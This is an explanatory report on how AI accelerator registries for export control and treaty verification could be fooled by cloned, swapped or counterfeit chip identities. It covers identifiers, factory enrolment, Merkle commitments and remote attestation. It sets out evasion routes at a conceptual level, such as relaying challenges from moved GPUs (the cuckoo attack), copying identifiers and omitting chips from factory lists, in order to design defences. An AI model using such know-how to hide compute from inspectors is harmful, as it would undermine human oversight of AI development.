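# Cloning, Swapping and Counterfeiting of Chip Identities in an AI Accelerator Registry

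## What an accelerator registry records and how an entry can be false

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for neural network arithmetic that exchanges data with other chips fast enough for thousands of them to work as one machine. Examples are Google's TPUs, Nvidia's A100 and H100, and AMD's MI250. Developers of the largest AI models run hundreds or thousands of these chips together for weeks or months. Gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 have slower links to other cards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses this difference to exclude consumer hardware from its proposed monitoring scheme.

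An accelerator registry is a list of AI accelerators, with one entry per chip, that a government or international body can use to tell how many exist, who owns them and where they are. One reason to want such a list is export control. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced accelerators to China. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces the restriction, had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS.

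The other reason is to regulate AI itself, at home or by treaty. Shavit points out that training a harmless model and training a dangerous one take the same hardware, so an inspector learns little from knowing only where the data centres are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips rather than buildings, because training can be spread over many sites that act as one, a covert data centre may be hard to spot, and the chips come from a narrow supply chain.

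### What an entry contains, and what inspectors would do with it

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines how inspectors might check a hypothetical treaty, though he stresses that he is not recommending one. Each state would report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and keep the report up to date. CNAS, writing about a purely American registry of exports, adds the owner, who would have to report a chip's resale, destruction or loss. An entry on this model holds an identifier, a model name, an owner, a location and some history. Only the identifier ties the entry to a particular chip, so the other fields help an inspector only if the identifier leads to the right one.

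In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware saves occasional snapshots of the model in its memory, the owner keeps training records that explain the snapshots, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. The scheme accounts for chips to stop an owner from buying more than he declares. Baker proposes that inspectors choose a random sample of the identifiers a site has reported and ask the operator to produce those chips. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count chips and install cameras, or alternatively chips that report their own location. Such chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

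CNAS put numbers on the sampling. Suppose that S chips are in the registry and N of them have gone astray. The number of random inspections that will turn up at least one stray with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

With S at one million, N at 10,000 (roughly one large training cluster) and p at 0.9, n is 229, or about 460 inspections a year if BIS wants that confidence for every six-month period. In the cheapest version, the owner posts the chip to a US commercial office abroad, where an official scans its identifier and checks for tampering with a high-resolution camera, probably in under ten minutes. The scheme's low cost depends on an assumption not in the formula, that a stray chip will fail inspection if selected. An owner with a convincing substitute would pass.

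### The position in December 2026

No universal registry of accelerators appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest things to one are a commercial tool and a pending law, both American.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of accelerator it sells, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Even if all of those were abroad, they would be about a tenth of the million controlled chips that CNAS believed had left the country by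 2023.

Nvidia did not specify when the duty starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a cloud firm that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an earlier, narrower requirement for Southeast Asian firms that wanted official partner status. Participation was otherwise voluntary then, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

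According to Nvidia, customers use the tool by installing a small program on each server. The program lists the GPUs and, on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations only, collects signed measurements of each chip's configuration, which an Nvidia service compares with the expected values. This check is called attestation. Hopper chips, which include the H100, get the inventory without attestation, and the A100's generation is not on the list of supported hardware. Tom's Hardware cites an investigation by the non-profit C4ADS that found both of these older models, the A100 and the H100, among $13.4 million worth of GPUs moving along Southeast Asian trade routes.

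The law is the Chip Security Act, which its sponsors introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The latest report is Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, written just after a Senate hearing on 3 December. Her unnamed sources said the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to put the Act into the final defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

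The Act would have the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad. According to Infobae, a site inspection, a sworn statement or a signal from the chip would each satisfy the requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and perhaps unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply but never put it in writing.

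Neither the tool nor the Act is a registry in Baker's sense, but both would depend on reliable chip identities. A company can swear a false statement. A location signal gives the position of whatever device sent it, so using it to locate a particular chip requires proof that the chip sent it.

### One entry, one chip

An inspector can trust a registry if every entry corresponds to an existing chip, no two chips share an entry, and each entry's chip is the one originally enrolled. Enrolling a chip here means recording its identifier, public key or physical fingerprint before delivery.

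A dummy is a non-working replica that sits where a registered unit should be, so the entry has no accelerator to match it (the section on site inspections discusses a case involving dummy servers). A clone is a chip or other device that presents another chip's identity, so two devices share one entry. In a swap, somebody replaces a registered unit with another and leaves the entry unchanged. A counterfeit is a chip whose seller or owner misrepresents its model, grade, origin or condition.

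Cloning, swapping and counterfeiting overlap in practice. The substitute in a swap is often a counterfeit, because the swapper wants to leave behind something cheaper than the chip they take. It usually has to be a clone as well, since it must report the removed chip's identifier when queried. A counterfeit can also be enrolled in the registry as genuine. Its entry is then wrong from the start, and every later comparison with the enrolled record will appear to confirm it.

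Chips with no registry entry are a separate problem from false entries. Baker proposes detecting them at the factory by putting instruments on the chip-making machines, tracking purchases of materials and monitoring everything that leaves the site. Shavit concedes that hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already on the market in 2023, many without the security features his proposal needs and some perhaps impossible for any government to locate. Checking identifiers won't find unregistered chips while they stay hidden, but they matter here because they can be turned into clones of registered chips.

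### A registry with 10,000 entries

Suppose an owner with 10,000 entries has 20,000 accelerators and gives each identity to two of them. One set is in the declared data centre and the other is in an undeclared building. An inspector who checked a random sample of the entries, or even all 10,000, would find a working chip with the right identifier every time. The owner has hidden 10,000 chips, the size of CNAS's large training cluster. Exposing the copies requires evidence from outside the declared site, such as the same identity appearing in two places at once.

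Copying an identity does not create an accelerator, so the second 10,000 chips must have escaped enrolment somewhere. A chip in a secret building can compute without an identity. It needs one only when an inspector, a buyer or a remote check requires it, and few people check at present. That could change, because Foster plans to propose that operators of advanced processors hold licences and that each processor verify the licence before connecting, Infobae reports. Under such a rule, a chip would need an identity to run, and owners of unregistered chips would have a much stronger reason to copy an identity.

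Now suppose the owner has only the 10,000 registered chips and replaces 1,000 of them with slower look-alikes. The count is still 10,000, and the 1,000 real accelerators can be used elsewhere. Sampling works well here if the inspector can recognise a look-alike. Because one chip in ten is false, the CNAS formula gives 22 inspections for a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one look-alike. If the examination exposes only one look-alike in ten, the effective share of false chips drops to 1 per cent and the number of inspections rises to 229. If it exposes none, even examining all 10,000 chips will not reveal the swap.

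Routine replacement of failed chips can help hide a swap. CNAS estimated, from a specification sheet and a rough correction for hard use, that about 5 per cent of A100s fail each year. At that rate, a site of this size would replace about 500 failed chips a year.

The example is also relevant to how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected chip diversion. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If Nvidia only counted the GPUs, it could rule out missing units but not swapped ones.

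### Keys, signatures and certificates

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it, whether the number is printed or reported by software on request. Cryptography lets a chip prove its identity without revealing the secret behind the proof. The chip holds a secret key, a very large random number that should never leave it. The registry publishes a public key computed from that secret key. If the designers chose the scheme well, no known practical method can recover the secret key from the public one.

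To test a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random message m. The chip signs m with its secret key s, producing the signature σ = Sign(s, m). The verifier then computes Verify(P, m, σ) with the public key P, which returns "true" only if σ was produced from m using s. The message has to be fresh because a cheat could otherwise replay an old signature.

In a certificate, the manufacturer states that a particular public key belongs to the chip with a particular identifier, and signs the statement with its own key. The verifier then needs to know only the manufacturer's public key in advance, rather than the key of every chip. Fleet Intelligence works this way, with certificates on the chip that lead back to Nvidia.

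A valid signature shows only that some device with the secret key computed it after the verifier sent the message. That device may not be the package in front of the inspector, a second device may hold the same key, and the chip may be slower than its entry says. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts it can fake the location. The manufacturer's signing key is even more valuable to an attacker, because whoever holds it can certify chips that never existed.

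### Who would cheat

Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. This assumption fits every adversary considered here, because an owner who does not mind discovery can simply move the chips elsewhere. The adversaries differ in the means they have.

A reseller wants to profit from the price difference. He resells a few chips without reporting the sale, or sells a lesser chip as a better model, using false labels, forged papers and perhaps software that misreports the model. In 2023, CNAS thought that independent entrepreneurs, more than state-backed networks, were smuggling chips into China, and guessed that hundreds of chips, possibly the low thousands, were smuggled that year. A well-protected secret key is probably enough to stop this kind of fraud if the buyer or inspector asks for a signature.

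A smuggling network has money, shell companies, several sites and sometimes people inside the firms that handle the servers. US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, Asianet Newsable reports. A network can fill racks with dummies, collect identities from broken chips, or forward an inspector's challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. CNAS estimated that a concerted effort could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though its simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. A network could also hire a laboratory, but an attack makes little commercial sense if it costs more per chip than the $40,000 at which CNAS priced a controlled chip.

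A state with a semiconductor laboratory can open the package, examine the die, try to extract the key and manufacture look-alikes. It can also place people in the factory. Scher and Thiergart take well-resourced states as their main threat, and Shavit wants a system that withstands government hacking groups willing to attack hardware, software and the supply chain. The cost per chip hardly deters such a state, but the amount of work may. If extracting one key took a week at a laboratory bench, cloning 1,000 chips at that bench would take about nineteen years, whereas a stolen manufacturer's key would work for all of them at once.

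## Choosing the identifier and recording it at the factory

An accelerator ships with several identifiers, not all of which belong to the same part. The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. The package is the sealed unit that holds one or more dies and their memory, and the board is the circuit board that carries the package. If a registry records a board's number as the package's, the entry becomes wrong when someone moves the package to another board.

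### The candidate identifiers

Every Nvidia GPU has a label with a serial number and a bar code. On an H100 card, the label is on the rear plate near the mounting bracket, according to Nvidia (2023). Software can read the same number. Nvidia's *Device Queries*, the reference for the library that retrieves information about a GPU, describes it as a globally unique board serial number that matches the physical tag. The query works on products with an InfoROM, a small memory on the board for configuration and state data, so the number is probably stored there.

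Nvidia calls the serial number immutable, which probably means only that normal use doesn't change it. The manual for nvidia-smi, Nvidia's command-line management tool, refers to the version of the InfoROM "flashed on the board", and a skilled attacker can probably reflash a memory that a factory can flash. The tool checks the InfoROM's checksum, but a plain checksum catches accidental damage rather than forgery, because a forger can calculate a new one.

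The software also reports a GPU identifier, or UUID, which appears on no label and belongs to the GPU rather than the board. This difference matters because several GPUs on one board may share the board's serial number, according to the manual. However, an owner can divide one Nvidia GPU into several smaller virtual ones, each with its own UUID, so counting every UUID can overstate the number of chips.

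Whoever controls the server controls the program that answers these queries. An owner could replace Nvidia's library with one that returns any UUID, without touching the chip. The server's management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard, can also read the serial number, but the owner controls that too.

An electronic chip ID (ECID) is harder to change because it is part of the die. The manufacturer writes it into one-time fuses, tiny elements that an electric current permanently alters. According to Naci Cankaya's newsletter post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the ID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer (the silicon disc on which a factory makes many dies at once) and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it without opening the package by connecting a standard adapter to test pins on the board, but only if the manufacturer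 leaves the test port usable on the chips it ships.

The fuses change in only one direction, so an attacker with electrical access can corrupt an ECID but cannot freely choose a new one. If a blown fuse counts as 1, he can turn 0110 into 0111 but not into 0101. A manufacturer could make every such change visible by giving all valid numbers the same count of 1s, because blowing any more fuses would then produce an invalid number. Cankaya argues that to write an arbitrary number, an attacker would have to open the package, rework the bare die with a focused ion beam and reseal it well enough to satisfy an analysis laboratory. But the ECID is not secret, and a purpose-built look-alike can return the same number to an inspector's adapter.

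Only the device identity key resists copying by someone who has already seen the chip's answers. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how the H100 uses one. Nvidia burns the key into the die's fuses during manufacture, and only a security processor on the chip can read it. A separate attestation key signs the chip's reports. Their account of which processor does what is partly inferred, because the GPU's firmware is closed. They intercepted traffic between Nvidia's software and the hardware and compared it with Nvidia's patents. A conference talk they cite attributes attestation to a different processor, but this doesn't matter for a registry because both processors are inside the GPU.

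| Identifier | What it identifies | Who can read it | What copying it takes | What moving it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Board | Anyone who can see the board | A label printer | Peeling it off, or changing the package beneath it |
| Board serial number in rewritable memory | Board, possibly with several GPUs | Software on the server or its management controller | Rewriting another board's memory, or software that misreports the number | Moving the memory component, or changing the package on the board |
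| Software-reported GPU identifier (UUID) | GPU as the software sees it, or a virtual slice of one | Any suitable program on the server | Software that returns a chosen value | The same as copying |
| ECID in one-time fuses | Die | Someone with the board, an adapter and a working test port | A look-alike that returns the number; altering a real die takes a laboratory | Moving the die, normally with its package |
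| Device identity key | Die that holds the key | Nobody should be able to read the secret; anyone with the public key can check a signature | Extracting the secret, or keeping a copy at the factory | Moving the die, normally with its package |

The server has identifiers too. Recent Nvidia software can report the chassis serial number and the slot that a GPU occupies. These identifiers change whenever a technician moves the GPU, so they belong in the location field of a registry entry.

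A sensible entry would use the public half of the device identity key as its main identifier. It would also list the ECID as a physical cross-check and the serial number for people handling boxes. Nvidia introduced its attestation features with the Hopper generation, so for older accelerators a registry may have to rely on the ECID and serial number, which are weaker identifiers, perhaps with a physical fingerprint from each chip.

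### A key on the board does not identify the accelerator

A signature identifies whichever component holds the signing key. A root of trust is hardware that the other security checks rely on to behave correctly, and a modern AI server contains several. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) describes separate security components whose certificates lead back to an Nvidia root. According to Nvidia's *TPM Certificates* (2026), the company's switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack, sign with a key in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip.

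Suppose a board has such a component and somebody replaces the accelerator package with a slower one. The component still holds its key and answers challenges correctly. A cheat can also move the component to another board, which transfers the registered identity without the original accelerator. Both changes take soldering skill, but neither requires extracting a key.

The external component could request a signature from the accelerator and include it in its report. That would be an improvement, but the evidence about the accelerator would come from the accelerator's key, which a registry could challenge directly. The external component remains useful for checking the rest of the board.

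A manufacturer's documents do not always make clear where a key is stored. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a security unit that gives each device made by Graphcore, a British maker of AI processors, a unique cryptographic identity. One of the unit's keys is called the Card Identity Key. Before enrolling such a card, a registry would need to know whether the key would stay the same if the card's processor were replaced.

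### Packages with two dies

Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs and AMD's MI250 both have two computing dies in one package. A Blackwell package normally appears to software as one GPU, while an MI250 appears as two. A registry that copied its count from software would therefore give a Blackwell package one entry and an MI250 two.

One entry per package is the better rule because firms sell, install and replace packages whole, and separating the dies would probably destroy them. The entry should list the ECID of each computing die and state which die holds the device identity key. If each die has its own key, the entry should list both public keys.

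If an entry recorded only one of the package's two ECIDs, a dishonest manufacturer could enrol the second die as a separate package, creating an entry for an accelerator that does not exist. Recording both lets the registry reject any die that appears in two packages. The entry should also include the board's serial number, but in a field that an authorised repairer can update.

### Enrolment in order

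Enrolment begins while the dies are still on the wafer. A test machine touches probes to each die, checks whether it works and blows the fuses that encode its ECID. The factory records the die's lot, wafer, position and test result in its database. It should keep the records of dies that fail and note what happened to them. Otherwise, a die that an employee marks as scrap and later salvages will have no history.

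The manufacturer can give the chip its secret key at wafer test or after packaging. The matching public key is then certified. Gu and colleagues found a chain of five certificates in the H100: those for Nvidia's root, the chip model, the provisioner that certifies individual devices, the device and the attestation key. The key in each certificate signs the next certificate, and the attestation key signs the report, so a verifier who trusts the root can check a report by working down the chain.

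A certificate chain has several levels so that the root key, the most valuable one, can stay away from the production line. For its switch trays, Nvidia keeps the second-level authority at headquarters, and a third-level authority at the manufacturing facility certifies each device. A thief who broke into the facility's system could certify false devices in that facility's name but would not have the root key.

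The manufacturer must also bind the key to a model and a package. Dies of one design can become different products, because manufacturers switch off faulty sections and sell the result as a lower grade. The final grade is not certain until the package has passed its last tests. A certificate issued earlier can name the die's design, but the registry also needs a signed statement that this public key and these ECIDs belong to a package of this model. Without it, someone could use a genuine key to support a false claim about the grade.

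Finally, the manufacturer sends the record to the registry before the package ships. The registry checks the manufacturer's signature and searches existing entries for the same ECID, public key or serial number. It should also have the finished chip sign a fresh challenge, to confirm that the key in the record belongs to that chip. Factory staff can take a physical fingerprint at the same time.

### Making the key on the chip or outside it

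With injection, a machine outside the chip generates the secret key and writes it into the fuses. The method is simple, and the manufacturer can test one good random number generator instead of relying on a small one in every die. But the machine holds the secret, at least briefly. A faulty or compromised machine can keep a copy, and anyone who has the copy can later build a clone without attacking the chip.

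With generation on the chip, the secret never leaves the die and only the public key comes out, so there is no outside copy to steal. But the chip must produce good random numbers, possibly the first time anyone switches it on. If N chips each pick a key at random from 2^k equally likely values, the expected number of pairs with the same key is about

N² / 2^(k+1).

For a million chips and k = 256, the result is negligible. If a design fault leaves only 32 bits of real randomness, the formula gives about 116 matching pairs. The chips in each pair would be accidental clones, and an attacker could also find their secrets by trying every possible value.

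When a chip generates its own key, the factory must also establish that the public key came from the chip on the test bench. The usual method is a certificate signing request, a message that contains a public key and a signature made with the matching secret key. The signature shows that the sender has the secret key. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, notes that the existing command for obtaining such a request does not show which device produced it. Somebody could generate a key on a laptop and have it certified as a chip's.

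To address this, the draft has the device sign the whole request, together with a fresh random number from the requester, using another key that already has a certificate. This works for every key except the first. A new die has no certified key, so the factory has to rely on its physical control of the line, such as a direct connection between the die and the machine that records its public key. Either method can be used when the key is burned into fuses, as it is on Nvidia's H100.

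### Which of a chip's keys to register

A modern chip may have several key pairs, and some of them change during its life. Many designs follow the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. The chip starts with a unique device secret U and, as it boots, combines it with a hash of each piece of code it is about to run. A hash is a short, fixed-length number that a function H computes from data of any length. Any change to the data almost certainly changes it. In simplified form,

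K₁ = f(U, H(first code)) and K₂ = f(K₁, H(next code)),

where f is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The chip derives a key pair from each secret. If an update alters the first code, K₁ changes and K₂ changes with it.

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the arrangement on a current network chip. Nvidia provisions the device certificate during manufacture and stores it in write-protected memory. At boot, the chip produces two more certificates, which contain hashes of the firmware, and signs its measurements with the second certificate's key. If a registry used that key as the identifier, the chip would no longer match its entry after the next firmware update. The registry should instead record the stable device key and verify the certificate chain from it to the key that signs the measurements.

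According to the Open Compute Project draft, Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, derives its first identity key from the device secret alone. A second key also depends on "field entropy", random bits that the owner can burn into more fuses when the chip arrives. A thief who copied the device secret in the supply chain would not know these bits, so he could not compute the second key.

That protects a data-centre operator from his suppliers. It gives a registry less protection against the operator, because he chooses the bits. If he also obtained the device secret, he could compute the second key for a clone. For the registry to benefit, an inspector or another trusted party would have to burn the bits and keep them secret from the operator.

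The draft also allows several bodies, such as the manufacturer, the data centre and a tenant, to certify the same device. A registry could do the same. It would need to trust the manufacturer's certificate chain at enrolment, but someone who later stole the manufacturer's signing key could not use it to add chips that carry the registry's certificate. Current hardware support varies. ConnectX-9 has spare slots for customers' certificate chains, but Nvidia's external roots of trust do not support attestation certificates from anyone but Nvidia. The draft is also unfinished, and its section on discovering a device's identity keys is still a placeholder.

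### Duplicates that begin at the factory

A factory can give two chips the same identity during normal operation. For example, an injection machine might write a key to a die, then reuse that key for the next die when the first fails a test. If the failed die later turns out to work and somebody sells it, two chips have the same secret and produce equally valid signatures. A registry that compares public keys will detect the duplicate when the manufacturer tries to enrol the second chip. It can't detect a duplicate that never reaches enrolment, so a dishonest employee would keep the second chip from being enrolled.

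Two chips with different keys can also be certified under the same serial number. This can happen if two certifying authorities work in parallel without checking a common list. Nvidia's switch-tray documents mention multiple instances of the certifying authority for each manufacturing facility, and its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists at least two parallel authorities for the switch trays of its Vera Rubin generation. Parallel authorities are normal on a busy production line, and nothing in these documents suggests that Nvidia has issued duplicates.

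A verifier who checks only the chain and the serial number would accept both chips. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports a device certificate's current status, but both certificates would presumably appear valid until somebody revoked one. The registry can avoid the problem by storing the enrolled public key and rejecting any other key under the same serial number. A second certificate may simply be one that an operator issued for the same device, but two different factory keys under one ECID or serial number are suspicious, and the registry should hold both records until the manufacturer explains them.

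Omitting a chip from the record causes no collision. If a factory makes 1,000 accelerators and reports 950, all 950 entries can be accurate and every signature can verify. The other 50 are unregistered, so an owner can hide them or turn them into clones, however good the cryptography on the registered chips.

### Committing to the factory's list

Somebody could also alter the factory's list later, to remove a chip that has gone missing or add one to give it a false history. A Merkle tree lets a manufacturer commit to a list without publishing it, by reducing the whole list to one hash. This requires a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output.

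Take a factory with four chips. It hashes each chip's record to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes again:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄),

where ‖ means "followed by". One more step gives the root, R = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄), and the factory publishes R.

Years later an inspector finds chip 3 and wants to know whether it was on the list. The factory gives him the record for chip 3, h₄ and h₁₂. He hashes the record to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with that to get a root. If the root equals R, the record was in the original list. If anyone has changed even one digit of the record, the root will differ. The inspector never sees the other three records, and for a list of about a million chips he would need only 20 hashes.

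Cankaya proposes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, do this with its records of chip identifiers. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch and could keep the batch size secret. The same structure underlies Certificate Transparency, a public logging system that has recorded more than 2.5 billion website certificates since 2013. Cankaya's main worry is insiders. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, over the alleged theft of secrets about its manufacturing process, and investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of company screens. Cankaya reasons that an employee with similar access could help smugglers by editing production records.

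His account of those records is inference. He writes in both the title and the text that TSMC "most definitely" has them, but elsewhere in the post he says only "in all likelihood". He points out that the standard for ECIDs is over ten years old and that a chip manufacturer needs some identifier to track faults and yields, which makes the inference plausible. He cites no TSMC document describing the archive or its contents. Even a complete archive would list only dies, so a registry would still need records from the packaging stage to learn which dies went into which accelerators.

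The proposal is cheap, as Cankaya says, but hashing alone would not keep the records secret, because an ECID made of a lot, a wafer and a position is easy to guess. In the four-chip example, the inspector who receives h₄ could hash likely records for chip 4 until one matched. TSMC can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it. It would also have to prove, with each new root, that the new tree contains all of the old one.

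A published root proves that nobody has altered the list since publication, but not that the list was complete or true on that day. If the factory had made a fifth chip and left it out, R would look no different and all four proofs would still work. The commitment would help only if an inspector later found the fifth chip. The factory could not then produce a valid proof for it or add it to the old list.

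Cankaya calls this objection "somewhat contrived" in a footnote. He argues that to exploit the gap, a government would have had to order secret chips before it had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without any outsider or whistleblower noticing. This is a fair point about existing chips, but it is weaker for future batches, whose makers will know what an unlisted chip is worth. An insider who could edit a record after publication might also be able to leave it out beforehand.

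Inspectors with access to the full list could look for some omissions, because each ECID encodes the die's lot, wafer and position on the wafer. A missing die leaves a hole in the map of its wafer, and a missing wafer leaves a gap in the numbering of its lot. If the factory has left out an entire lot, the list may contain no gap, and inspectors would need a figure from elsewhere, such as the number of blank wafers the factory bought.

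## Asking a chip to prove its identity remotely

Once a registry has a chip's public key on file, it can ask the chip for an attestation over a network at any time. Nvidia designed this feature for cloud tenants rather than registries. A tenant who uses confidential computing wants to keep his data secret from the firm that owns the machine he rents. His software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the computer whose memory the central processor (CPU) encrypts. The software checks the GPU's attestation before sending the GPU any secrets.

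According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia's design assumes that the owner may control the server's software, try to replace the GPU's firmware and listen to the traffic between CPU and GPU. It treats physical removal of the GPU only as denial of service, because the tenant loses the use of the GPU but not his data. A registry, however, has no secrets on the GPU, and the main threat to it is an owner who removes the GPU and keeps answering identity checks on its behalf.

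### One attestation from start to finish

The registry picks a random number c and sends it to the server that should contain the GPU. In the service that Intel (2026) offers for checking Intel CPUs and Nvidia GPUs together, c is 32 bytes long, so nobody can guess it and prepare an answer in advance. Nvidia's driver, the program through which the server operates the GPU, gets the answer and passes it on. The registry therefore communicates with the chip only through a computer that the owner controls.

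The GPU does not sign the answer with the device identity key in its fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, permanent code on the chip runs first at start-up, then loads and checks the first piece of replaceable firmware. The GPU measures its security fuses and derives an attestation key pair from the measurements. The device identity key signs a certificate for the public half, A, and the secret half, a, signs the report:

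σ = Sign(a, R).

The report R contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, a data block that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and c.

As with the H100's key storage, part of this account is inferred from patents and talks. Gu and colleagues do not know how the firmware for one of the GPU's security processors reaches the chip, and they label their description of how the GPU checks that firmware as speculation. These uncertainties do not affect what a verifier receives or how it checks the answer.

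The verifier next examines the five certificates that connect the attestation key to Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device identity key, and the driver supplies the other three. Because the owner could have altered the driver to deliver an entirely false chain, including a false root, the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

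A certificate can be genuine even if someone has stolen the key it certifies, so the verifier checks with Nvidia's online status service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain. In Intel's sample result, the service's response contains a matching random number, which prevents an owner who controls the network from replaying an old "good" status. The check finds only the stolen keys that Nvidia knows about. It is still essential because the device certificates in the sample expire on 31 December 9999, so a stolen key's certificate would in practice stay valid until Nvidia revoked it.

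If the chain is sound, the verifier uses A to check σ and confirms that R contains the c it sent. It then downloads signed lists of the correct hashes for that driver and firmware version and compares them with the 64 records. A mismatch means the GPU is not in a state Nvidia expects. A registry should take that seriously, because altered firmware might misuse the keys.

### Comparing the answer with the registry entry

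So far, the verifier has established that a genuine Nvidia GPU in an approved state answered, but not which one. Intel's service returns a single true-or-false result for all the GPUs in a request, and Intel recommends it as the main field for a customer's pass-or-fail policy. That may be all a tenant needs. But if a registry checked only that field, an owner who had sold a registered GPU could pass that GPU's check using any other genuine one he still had.

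The registry must therefore add its own test, accepting the answer only if the public key in the device identity certificate is the same as the key in the registry entry. Intel's result also includes a long identification number for each GPU, which the registry can use as a cross-check.

The reported hardware model may also identify the chip design rather than the product. Intel lists the B200 among the GPUs its service supports, but the sample result gives the hardware model as GB100, Nvidia's name for the design. To confirm the product or grade, a registry would have to check the manufacturer's enrolment record.

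Remote checks take little enough work that the registry could check every GPU instead of a sample. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs per request, so a site with 10,000 GPUs could have them all checked in 1,250 requests. The registry could run the signature checks on its own computers, but it would still depend on Nvidia for the reference hashes and the revocation status.

### What Blackwell changed

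When Gu and colleagues studied the H100 in 2025, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, because Nvidia had not yet enabled confidential computing across several. They expected the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt the links between GPUs, which would stay unencrypted on Hopper, the H100's generation. They also expected Blackwell to support Trusted I/O, a set of standards that lets an approved device read and write a virtual machine's private memory directly.

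By June 2026, Intel's service could check several GPUs in one request on the H100 as well as the Blackwell B200. The sample result for two Blackwell GPUs lists the checks already described: a matching challenge, a verified signature, a certificate chain, revocation status and reference hashes. Nothing in it suggests that Blackwell changed the basic way a GPU proves its identity.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports attestation on Blackwell but not on Hopper. A registry can still have the H100, a Hopper chip, attest through its confidential computing mode, but this may require the owner's cooperation, because one of Intel's programs for collecting the evidence works only if that mode is switched on.

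### Relays and the cuckoo attack

A valid attestation proves that something with access to the key answered recently. Like any other signature, it does not prove where the responding device is or whether it is the only holder of the key.

An owner could move a registered GPU to an undeclared data centre 2,000 km away and leave a small program running at the declared site. When a challenge arrives, the program forwards it to the GPU, waits for the signed report and returns it as if the GPU were still there. This relay passes every test described so far, because the registered GPU did sign the registry's challenge.

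Bryan Parno, a computer security researcher, described the same problem for ordinary computers in 2008 and named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. To check whether his computer is free of malicious software, a user sends a query to its TPM, the computer's security chip. Malicious software intercepts the query and forwards it to the TPM in a different computer, which the attacker controls. The second TPM is genuine and returns a valid response, but the response describes the attacker's computer, and the user believes it describes his own.

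A user who knew which key his own TPM held would notice the substitution. A registry knows which key each registered GPU holds, so a cheat cannot use someone else's GPU to answer for a missing one and has to relay the challenge to the registered GPU itself. A relay can make an entry's location false and hide that the declared server contains a dummy, but it cannot make one GPU answer for two entries with different keys.

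A relay also requires the distant GPU to stay powered, connected and able to respond whenever the registry sends a request. A network that operates both sites can easily arrange this, but a reseller who smuggles a few cards and never hears from the buyer again can't, so the registry will stop receiving responses for his entries. Short interruptions for signing would hardly affect the GPU's other work.

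### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that a system relying on Nvidia's attestation could accept a GPU report from the wrong computer. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed the attack in October 2025. A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as a confidential virtual machine, is a protected area of a processor that should keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner.

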